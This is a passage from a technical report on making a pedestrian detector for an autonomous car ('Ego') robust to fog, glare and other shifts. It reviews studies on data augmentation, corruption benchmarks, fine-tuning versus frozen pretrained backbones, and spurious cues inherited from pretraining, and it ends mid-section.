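To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues take an ordinarily trained network and record the output of its last hidden layer, a list of numbers f̂(x) that summarises the image. The effect of a transformation t is the average change in that summary over a set of images:

f(t) = average over x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ].

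The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖,

where f̄(c) is the average effect of the corruption. They use the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

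They calculated this distance for 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). The measure worked poorly for changes in brightness and failed to predict how well AutoAugment would do on fog, and both conditions matter in driving.

Mintun and colleagues then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard. Error rates are in per cent, and the gains are reductions in error compared with ordinary training:

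| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost almost all of its benefit on the new set. AugMix kept more than half. DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a second network with randomly disturbed weights, kept about half of its gain when combined with AugMix. The gains from broad methods therefore carried over better than those from narrow ones. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the losses are probably not due to the set being harder.

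Even the remaining gains depended on a few corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian did about as well as ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend reserving some corruption types for the final test, as is done with data. They note that a driving system might fail in glare despite scoring well on the usual benchmarks. Ego's developers could follow this advice by keeping simulated glare out of training and testing on it once, at the end.

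### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

All these tests used existing photographs altered with software. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs. One of these shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

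A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs as well, so a higher score there does not prove that a training method improved robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve. Suppose that augmentation raises a classifier from 76% to 78% on the standard set and from 63% to 65% on new photographs. If ordinary models with 78% also score 65%, then ρ is zero, and the classifier is simply better overall.

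Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05). Most training methods designed for robustness gave little or no benefit on the natural distribution shifts tested. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but its effect was small and inconsistent. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

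One of their tests scores a classifier on the worst frame among neighbouring, nearly identical video frames. This resembles Ego's rule that the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such data set, so their answers were steadier than expected from their general accuracy. But ResNet-50 models with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without it.

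Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that augmentation does not help on natural shifts. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix reduced the error to 58.9%, and DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs hardly changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%). Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the error on the renditions only to 62.8%. They also found that gains on artificial blur carried over to 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken.

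They also trained classifiers to recognise types of business from street photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods helped much. French shopfronts have a different architecture and design, and filters and distortions do not reproduce those differences. Of all these experiments, this one is most like using a detector in Britain after training it on North American and Eastern European crossings.

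The two groups disagree less than it appears from their abstracts. Taori and colleagues also examined the renditions, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. The two groups still disagree about how far such a result generalises. Mintun and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they did not test it on real images. They suggest that gains transfer only when the artificial alterations resemble the real change. Augmentation can alter local properties of an image, such as blur and texture, but not the layout of a British crossing.

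### Simulated and real weather on the road

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to three data sets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. Standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their original performance. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks made the detectors considerably more robust. This is evidence that the gain carries over between very different alterations, but the weather effects in the benchmark were also artificial.

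Newer detectors have a higher baseline, but the 2026 test of three YOLO models and RT-DETR described earlier still found that accuracy fell steadily as corruption grew more severe. Developers now also commonly start with backbones pretrained on very large image collections. The gains measured on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet therefore cannot be added to a current detector's score, and the current detector has to be tested with and without augmentation.

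Evidence from real weather is scarcer. The fog experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues was a small but direct test of transfer. Training on simulated fog raised the score on real foggy photographs by about three points. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In that study, a neural network converted camera images directly into steering commands for a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with curves and parked cars.

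They first trained this network on 292,000 pairs of images and steering commands. For the robust version, they made one altered copy of each training image, choosing an alteration and its severity at random from about 40 types, and fine-tuned the network on the originals and the copies together. Both versions then drove the route three times in each condition:

| Real condition | Runs completed, original network | Runs completed, fine-tuned network |
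|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four adverse conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. This is strong evidence that simple simulated effects can help in real conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that varied alterations can work without being physically accurate. However, the experiment only partly tests unfamiliar conditions, because the alterations included simulated raindrops, sun glare and splatter, and only the wet road had no obvious counterpart among them.

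Several features of the experiment limit what it shows for Ego. The researchers trained and tested on the same street, although in different seasons. They compared only two networks, so part of the improvement may come from additional training. The fine-tuned network also followed its path slightly more closely in normal weather, which is consistent with that explanation. All 12 adverse runs succeeded, but even if they were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The street had no pedestrian crossing, and the network steered without having to report pedestrians.

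Lambertenghi and colleagues also added simulated disturbances to the live sensor data while the car was driving, and compared the results with tests on recorded images. Steering errors on the recordings correlated only moderately with failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56), and none of the five worst disturbances on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. Simulated raindrops caused sizeable errors on the recordings, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. A filter that removed low frequencies caused only small errors on the recordings but led to a collision near the end of the route.

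They found a similar mismatch with a lidar system that grouped points by geometric rules instead of using a learned detector. Under one type of noise, the system kept about 96% of its original detections on recorded scans, but the car failed at all three severities. During real runs, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, which may have disrupted the path planner. An average over frames would not show these brief gaps. Ego's requirement is defined over a video sequence for a similar reason. An augmented detector needs testing against that requirement as well as a single-image miss rate.

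The on-road results do not cover fog. The simulation software needed about 288 milliseconds to add fog to one camera image and 40 to add rain, but the limit on the car was 33, so the researchers could not use either effect while driving. They did not test in real fog either. Their success with glare and raindrops therefore does not show whether Ego can detect a person at 50 metres in fog.

Aher's DRIVE-C data set instead offers a controlled comparison. It contains 600 degraded clips, covering 12 corruptions at five severities, and each clip matches a clean original pixel for pixel. A developer can therefore attribute any change in a detector's output to the corruption. But Aher recorded the originals on two days in Michigan under sunny or cloudy skies, so all the fog, rain and snow is simulated.

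DRIVE-C can also support systems that recognise a degraded image and hand over control. Aher trained a model to estimate camera health from the video. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the intended values overall (0.34). They followed severity well for underexposed images (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16). The intended values are based on the chosen corruption and its severity, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether the detector could still find a pedestrian.

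Diffusion models can produce more convincing weather than these filters. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) used them in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* to repaint driving simulator images with new conditions, and added an automatic check to reject images whose content had changed. They used the images to find failures, which is less demanding than training because a failure on a generated image can be inspected and, if necessary, dismissed. Any gain from training on such images would still need to be confirmed on real ones.

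### Harm hidden by an average

An average over classes can hide a loss, just as an average over corruptions can. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) compared ImageNet classifiers trained with and without random cropping. Cropping normally raises average accuracy, but it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. They argue that the same alteration can preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. In a street scene, for example, strong blur may leave a lorry recognisable but erase a person who is 50 pixels tall.

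Such losses are easy to overlook when scores are averaged over classes. If augmentation raises a detector's score by two points on nine of its ten classes and lowers it by ten points on the tenth, pedestrians, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), including Balestriero, replied in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that many of the reported losses were less serious than they looked. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two overlapping classes. With more complete labels, many of the apparent errors were acceptable answers. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together, or differed only in fine details, and augmentation had shifted the model's predictions from one class to the other. Some real losses remained, which the team reduced by adjusting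 the augmentation for the affected classes.

Better labels can resolve only some of the errors that augmentation causes in a pedestrian detector. If the detector labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the error may be harmless, provided that the car stops for both. If the detector reports nothing, nothing triggers the car to stop, and better labels do not fix the error. Developers therefore need to know what the detector reported in place of each pedestrian it no longer identifies correctly. They can then adjust the augmentation for pedestrians, for example by limiting blur around small figures.

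This check requires separate results for pedestrians at each relevant distance and in each condition, with and without augmentation. Splitting the results this way can leave too few examples in each group to detect a harmful change. If the test set contains 100 distant pedestrians in real fog, an increase from 10 misses to 15 could easily be due to chance, but an increase of that size would matter at a crossing. The developers simulated fog because they had too few real foggy images, and the same shortage makes it hard for them to rule out that the simulation did harm.

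## What does a pretrained model add to robustness, and what does fine-tuning take away?

Augmentation covers only the differences that developers can simulate, but a pretrained backbone may also bring features learned from images of foreign streets and snow, and from images taken by poor cameras. How much of that breadth Ego's finished detector keeps depends on how the developers fine-tune it on their own street scenes.

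### Ways to reuse a backbone

Write the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), with the backbone g and a new head h, which usually starts from random weights. Developers choose which weights the downstream training may change:

| Method | What stays fixed | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | The whole backbone | A head with a single linear layer |
| Added modules | All original backbone weights | The head and some small new layers |
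| Partial freezing | The early layers of the backbone | The later layers and the head |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing | All weights, starting from their pretrained values |

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) describes freezing the first few layers as common practice for detectors. Those layers contain general features that are useful for almost any photograph.

The trained part of a model can be very small. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes an X-ray classifier with a frozen backbone of 7 billion weights and a trained head of about 2.1 million, or 0.03% as many. Modules added after the backbone leave its features unchanged. Modules can also be added inside the backbone, as in low-rank adaptation, which keeps a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product AB of two thin trainable matrices.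 For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 new weights instead of a million. The features then change even though the original weights stay fixed, so a developer who reports a "frozen" backbone should say where the new modules are.

### Benefits in ordinary tests

Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same detector on COCO, a set of 118,000 everyday photographs with labelled objects, starting either from random weights or from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector had an average precision of 40.3 points, compared with 36.8 for the one that started from random weights. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3 respectively, so pretraining saved time but did not improve the final result.

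Models trained with and without pretraining also scored almost the same with only 10,000 training images (26.0 and 25.9). With 3,500 images, pretraining raised the score from 9.3 to 16.0, and with 1,000 it raised the score from 3.5 to 9.9. It also helped on an older data set, PASCAL VOC, raising the score from 77.6 to 82.7, even though that set has about 15,000 training images. He et al. suspect the reason is that a VOC image contains 2.3 objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO. Ego's developers should therefore judge whether their data are scarce by counting different pedestrians and crossings, not video frames.

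ImageNet labels identify objects but not their positions, and pretraining on them did not help detectors locate objects precisely. When a box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.75, detectors trained from scratch scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than the pretrained ones. Ego has to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres, so its developers should measure position errors separately from missed detections. Raghu and colleagues likewise reported in 2019 that pretraining improved accuracy only slightly on medical images.

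These scores come from test images that resemble the training images, so they don't show whether the models are robust. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that pretraining might not improve accuracy and measured other properties. They pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, fine-tuned all the weights on the small CIFAR images, and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

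Some of the gains from pretraining were large. When the researchers replaced CIFAR-10 labels at random, the average error over all levels of replacement was 15.9% with pretraining and 28.7% without. When they made some classes up to 20 times rarer than others, the error on the rare classes was 8.8% with pretraining and 26.0% without. Both experiments tested faults in the training data, not changes between training and use. A developer whose data has hand-drawn boxes and few examples of running children has both faults, wrong labels and rare classes.

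Pretraining also improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated detector that reports "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 6.4 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3 to 3.6 on CIFAR-100. The pretrained networks were also better at flagging unfamiliar images such as textures and noise. On CIFAR-100, the probability that an unfamiliar image received a higher anomaly score than a familiar one rose from 69.4% to 83.1%. The ego vehicle could use such a score to decide when to hand over control. However, the calibration results come from ordinary test images, and a network that is well calibrated on those may still be overconfident in fog.

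Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining raised accuracy under adversarial attack from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 87%. This gain required adversarial training during both pretraining and fine-tuning. They found that ordinary pretraining did not give substantial protection, so a developer who downloads a standard backbone can't claim this benefit.

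### Effective robustness and CLIP

None of those experiments tested natural shifts. Labelled pretraining had helped little with such shifts, as the earlier test on paintings, toys and other renditions showed. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match web images with their captions, brought larger gains.

Effective robustness, ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), shows whether a model is more robust than its standard accuracy would predict. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained two easily compared models on ImageNet. Each had a new head on a CLIP backbone, but one was trained by linear probing and the other by full fine-tuning.

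The fine-tuned model was slightly better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 81.7% against 79.7%. On renditions, it scored only 52.4% against 70.6%. Since β rises with standard accuracy,

ρ(probe) − ρ(fine-tuned) = (70.6 − 52.4) + [β(81.7) − β(79.7)] > 18.2.

The model with the frozen backbone had at least 18 points more effective robustness on renditions, although both models started from the same CLIP weights. On ImageNetV2, the replication of the original test set, the frozen model scored 69.7% and the fine-tuned one 71.5%. That gap is about what we would expect from their standard accuracies, so freezing brought no clear gain in effective robustness there.

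Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretrained features transfer when the pretraining images cover both the downstream training data and the shifted data. Web captions describe paintings and toys as well as photographs, so CLIP had probably already learned from many renditions, which differ much less from its pretraining data than from ImageNet. By the same reasoning, a backbone should help Ego in fog only if its pretraining data included similar conditions.

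### How fine-tuning distorts features

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how fine-tuning can lose this advantage. Suppose that x₁ is the evidence for a pedestrian visible on clear days and x₂ is evidence that appears only in fog. The correct score is 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂. The backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v:

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 0.6, which correctly gives both kinds of evidence equal weight. The developers have only clear-day images, so x₂ = 0 in all their training data.

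Linear probing changes only v. It fits the clear-day images when 0.6v = 0.8, so v ≈ 1.33. The resulting model, 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, is also correct in fog, although the training set contained no foggy images.

Full fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together. Let the new head start at v = 0. For an image with x₁ = 1, the loss is (vb₁ − 0.8)². Changing b₂ has no effect on that loss, because x₂ is zero, so b₂ stays at 0.6 while v and b₁ both grow. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.36. Training therefore ends at v = 0.8 and b₁ = 1, where vb₁ = 0.8 and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The finished model is

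f(x) = 0.8x₁ + 0.48x₂.

It is perfect on clear days and 40% too low in fog. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because training changes the features in the directions that the training data contain and leaves the rest as they were, and the head then fits only the changed features. Stopping early does not help in this example because v is smaller at every earlier moment, which puts the fog weight, 0.6v, even further from 0.8.

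Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with many inputs. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing makes no error outside the range of the training data, while fine-tuning from a random head makes some error throughout training. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training data, because it can correct them. The proof does not cover real, nonlinear networks, so they also ran experiments on ten distribution shifts. Accuracies are in per cent:

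| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data, average of 6 sets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Satellite images, North America (training region) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| Satellite images, Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
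| CIFAR-10.1, a close replication of CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

The averages support the theory, but most of the nearly seven-point gap between fine-tuning and probing comes from three of the ten sets: the sketch experiment in the table, the ImageNet renditions, and a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The satellite images are a better guide for Ego, which moves from foreign crossings to British ones. On those images, probing scored 4.6 points higher than fine-tuning in the new regions and 7.4 points lower in the original one. On CIFAR-10.1, which has a very small shift, fine-tuning was almost ten points better than probing.

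Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The first distance is larger, as predicted, but only by about 13%, so distortion in a real network is much less one-sided than in the linear example.

### Keeping the robustness

The distortion in the linear example comes from the head's poor starting value. If the developers first train the head alone, v reaches 1.33 and the loss falls to zero. Full fine-tuning then leaves the model unchanged, and its predictions stay correct in fog. In practice the features are imperfect and fine-tuning still improves them, but they move much less than in ordinary fine-tuning, about 20 times less in the animal experiment.

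This two-step method had the best average accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test images, and it needs about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning because training a linear head takes little. On each of the ten shifted sets, it beat both alternatives or came within the margin of error of the better one. Stopping fine-tuning early was a poor substitute. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best accuracy on the shifted images, which a developer normally could not do, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing under the same rule.

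Another remedy is to average the weights of the old and new models:

w = (1 − α)·w_old + α·w_new.

In the linear example, averaging the probed model (the old one) and the fine-tuned model (the new one) with α = 0.5 gives v ≈ 1.07, b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 0.6, or about 0.85x₁ + 0.64x₂. This halves the error in fog, from 0.32 to 0.16, but introduces an error of 0.05 on clear days. Averaging can work in deep networks when the new model started from the old one and has stayed close to it. Two networks trained separately usually arrange their features differently, so their average may be useless. Developers have to choose α on validation images, so those images need to include some of the difficult conditions. The averaged network is also a new model, so the test results of the two original models do not apply to it.

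Augmentation can also help, because a single correctly labelled foggy image with x₂ = 1 would let fine-tuning correct b₂ as well. In this simple model, augmentation protects the features that the altered images use but leaves the others exposed to distortion, which is a reason to combine it with probing before fine-tuning or with weight averaging.

### Recent backbones in driving

Many developers now start from vision foundation models, which are large general-purpose backbones. DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a family of such models with up to 7 billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with 100 million weights trained on top of a fully frozen backbone. The combination set a new record on COCO, and its lead was especially clear on COCO-O, which tests the same task on shifted images. This is useful evidence for Ego because it concerns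 detection, although the objects are everyday ones and the scores are averages over many classes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, tested DINOv3 in three driving planners, which convert camera images into a path for the car. They took 2,304 real scenes and used a generative model to repaint each one in ten styles, such as heavy rain, snow, sunset and motion blur, while keeping the layout of the road. They then compared each planner's original backbone, the same backbone trained with five of the styles as augmentation, and a frozen DINOv3 trained without any of them. The test used the five styles that were in nobody's training data. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions and traffic violations with progress and comfort. Each cell gives the score on the original images, then on the repainted ones:

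| Planner | Original backbone | Original backbone with augmentation | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The frozen DINOv3 lost less than one point in every planner, while augmentation recovered only part of the original loss. These columns differ in architecture and upstream data as well as in freezing, but Wang and colleagues isolated freezing in a second test, with a smaller DINOv3 in the LTF planner. The frozen and fully fine-tuned versions both scored 86.4 on the original images. On the repainted ones, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned version 79.9. Fine-tuning removed more than half of DINOv3's lead over the original backbone and left the planner below the 81.9 that the original backbone reached with augmentation.

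This agrees well with Kumar and colleagues' findings and comes from a modern backbone on a driving task. However, the weather was synthetic and the road layout never changed, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar crossings. On a separate and harder set of driving scenes, the frozen DINOv3 scored 30.4 in LTF and 46.7 in GTRS-Dense, almost the same as augmentation, which scored 30.2 and 46.8. The frozen model had a clear advantage only in DiffusionDrive, where it scored 33.1 to augmentation's 29.5. None of the versions combined augmentation with a frozen DINOv3, a combination Ego's developers would probably want to try.

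A frozen backbone also needs a capable module after it. With two simple layers between DINOv3 and the LTF planner, the score on ordinary scenes was 81.4. Four layers raised it to 84.4, and adding a small convolutional network, which combines neighbouring features, raised it to 86.6. A car's computer may also be too small for the largest backbones, and results for a large model may not hold for a smaller version. In *Track-On2* (2025), a system that follows points through video, a small DINOv3 with 21 million weights did slightly worse than its predecessor, DINOv2, at the same size.

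### Medical images

Medical scans are unlike the images DINOv3 was pretrained on, which makes them a useful test of how well its features transfer. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the model frozen and trained small heads for a wide range of tasks. They report classification results as AUC, the probability that a scan with the disease scores higher than one without it.

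On chest X-rays with 14 conditions, the large DINOv3 reached an AUC of 0.787, against 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on medical images. On CT scans, the best DINOv3 model reached 0.798, against 0.731 for a specialised model. For finding tumours in microscope slides, the small DINOv3 scored 0.840, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, while UNI, a backbone pretrained on such slides, scored 0.965. DINOv3 also did very badly at tracing neurons in electron microscope images and outlining tumours in PET scans. Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 picks up anatomical shapes in PET scans, whereas the tumours show up as unusual metabolic activity. Larger DINOv3 models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

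Results also varied between classes within one data set, so a high score on one class can be a poor guide to the others. On endoscopy images, the small DINOv3 model outlined polyps better than any specialised model in the comparison, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap) of 93.9. For regions labelled as suspicious, it scored 25.3, compared with 82.6 for the best specialised model.

Because the backbone stayed frozen, these failures show only that DINOv3's features need adapting for pathology and PET, which is where Kumar and colleagues would expect fine-tuning to help. On dental X-rays, which are closer to the chest images, *DinoDental* (2026) found that DINOv3 nearly matched the best supervised backbones at outlining impacted teeth (mean IoU of 89.0% compared with 89.8%). For Ego, images from an ordinary colour camera are close to the upstream data, but thermal images would not be, so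 Ego's developers could not rely on the driving results for a thermal camera.

### Robot safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's ordinary controller proposes and substitutes a safer one if it predicts a collision or other failure. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, built camera-based filters with several backbones, either frozen or fine-tuned, and with a network trained from scratch. They tested them in three simulated tasks: a humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, a car seen from above that had to avoid two obstacles, and a vehicle with its own camera that had to reach a goal among hazards. The table gives the average number of time steps per run spent in a failure state, first with the backbone frozen and then fine-tuned:

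| Backbone | Apple task | Car seen from above | Vehicle with own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one summary vector | 1.28 → 0.42 | 4.96 → 0.60 | 48.62 → 30.68 |
| DINOv2, all image patches | 3.52 → 4.62 | 9.80 → 2.58 | 57.70 → 35.78 |
| VC-1 | 4.76 → 1.74 | 8.92 → 7.26 | 53.48 → 19.40 |
| R3M | 1.88 → 0.44 | 8.44 → 7.90 | 73.42 → 48.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40 → 5.30 | 8.76 → 5.50 | 54.82 → 19.74 |
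| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 |
| No safety filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 14 of these 15 cases, and in 16 of 18 when counting a sixth backbone that the researchers had trained on each task's own data. For the car seen from above, four of the five frozen backbones led to more violations than the controller with no filter, and after fine-tuning all five led to fewer. The network trained from scratch beat every frozen backbone in the task with the vehicle's own camera, but the fine-tuned DINOv2 with one summary vector beat that network in all three tasks.

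Filters that reduced violations sometimes also kept the robot from reaching its goal. In the task with the vehicle's own camera, the controller reached the goal in every run without a filter. With an R3M-based filter, it did so in 86% of runs when the backbone was frozen and 32% when it was fine-tuned. A filter can avoid many hazards by preventing the vehicle from making progress, just as a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would make Ego stop at every empty crossing. The developers therefore need to count false alarms as well as misses.

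These results seem to contradict the driving experiment, where freezing was better. They probably differ because Tabbara and colleagues trained and tested each filter in the same simulated environment. Fine-tuning usually does better when the test resembles the training data, and its disadvantage appears under a shift, which this experiment did not include. Ego's developers face both situations, since most of its driving is in clear weather and some is in fog. They could train the detector with a frozen backbone, with full fine-tuning, and with probing followed by fine-tuning, then compare the miss rates for distant pedestrians on clear roads and in real fog. If they compared the methods only on clear-road images, they would probably pick full fine-tuning and might not notice that it had made the detector worse in fog.

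## Which unverified behaviours can come with transferred features?

A frozen backbone keeps all its features, including those unwanted in a pedestrian detector. Freezing preserved DINOv3's tolerance of repainted weather, but it can also preserve an unwanted response to a fence or a sticker. Full fine-tuning removes some of this inherited behaviour, but it can also damage the features that help in fog. The inherited problems that matter most for safety are reliance on spurious cues, weakness to adversarial inputs, backdoors, and failures shared by redundant channels.

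### Why a downstream test can miss inherited behaviour

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why unwanted behaviour can survive retraining. The classifier computes a probability σ(w·x), where x is a list of input features, w is a list of weights, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a training example with label y, the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step, is

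(σ(w·x) − y)·x.

As in the earlier fog example, a feature that is zero in every training image therefore keeps its pretrained weight.

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a pedestrian is present and −1 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 when a chain-link fence stands in front of the scene and 0 otherwise. Pretraining has left a weight of −4 on x₂. Ego's developers fine-tune on street images without fences, which raises the weight on x₁ to 3 and leaves the −4 unchanged. When a pedestrian is in the open, the classifier gives a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95 that a pedestrian is present. When the pedestrian is behind a fence, the probability falls to σ(3 − 4) ≈ 0.27, so the car may not stop.

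Test images from the same recordings contain no fences either, so the score stays high. A separately collected test set can also be too small. If one street scene in 20,000 shows a person behind a fence, a random set of 10,000 scenes has a 61% chance of containing none. If the set does contain one, failing to detect that person hardly changes the average score.

Features in a deep network overlap, so fine-tuning may change the network's response to fences even if the fine-tuning data contains none. The change may be small, though. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports that fine-tuned weights stay close to their pretrained values even when the downstream images are very different from the upstream ones. It is therefore plausible that a fine-tuned network inherits behaviours from pretraining, but only an experiment can show whether a particular behaviour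 persists.

### Spurious cues

Salman and colleagues first used a cue they could control. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then adapted this network to several other image collections, none of which contained the square, and measured how often adding the square to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

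With a frozen backbone, the adapted networks were consistently more sensitive to the square than networks pretrained on the unaltered ImageNet. Full fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it. Other architectures resisted the effect better under full fine-tuning. The strength of the downstream effect was not clearly related to the number of dog photographs with the square, so a cue that is rare in the upstream data may still affect the adapted network.

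They also tried to correct the problem by adding the square at random to downstream images of every class, so that it no longer indicated the class. This worked when they retrained the whole network. With a frozen backbone, it did not completely remove the effect, probably because the head receives features in which the square is already mixed with other information.

In a more realistic experiment, Salman and colleagues used the unmodified ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include chain-link fences and tennis balls. They laid a fence pattern or a yellow ball over test images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and includes neither object. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions for these images almost evenly over the ten classes, while networks pre-trained on ImageNet gave heavily skewed predictions, whether the backbone was frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned.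 The fence pattern had a similar effect on pre-trained networks adapted to recognise birds, flowers, food and scenes.

This is close to what Ego's developers would do with a downloaded backbone. But the experiment measured a skew in predicted classes, so it doesn't show how often a detector would miss people behind fences. The overlays also covered the images more crudely than a real fence would.

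Cues can also come from objects that often appear together. In another experiment, the upstream photographs showed people with dogs but never with cats. The researchers then retrained the network on images of 485 dogs and 485 cats, with no people in view. People in the test images still affected whether the network chose "dog" or "cat", even after full fine-tuning. A pedestrian detector could inherit a similar link between people and the objects that surround them in upstream photographs.

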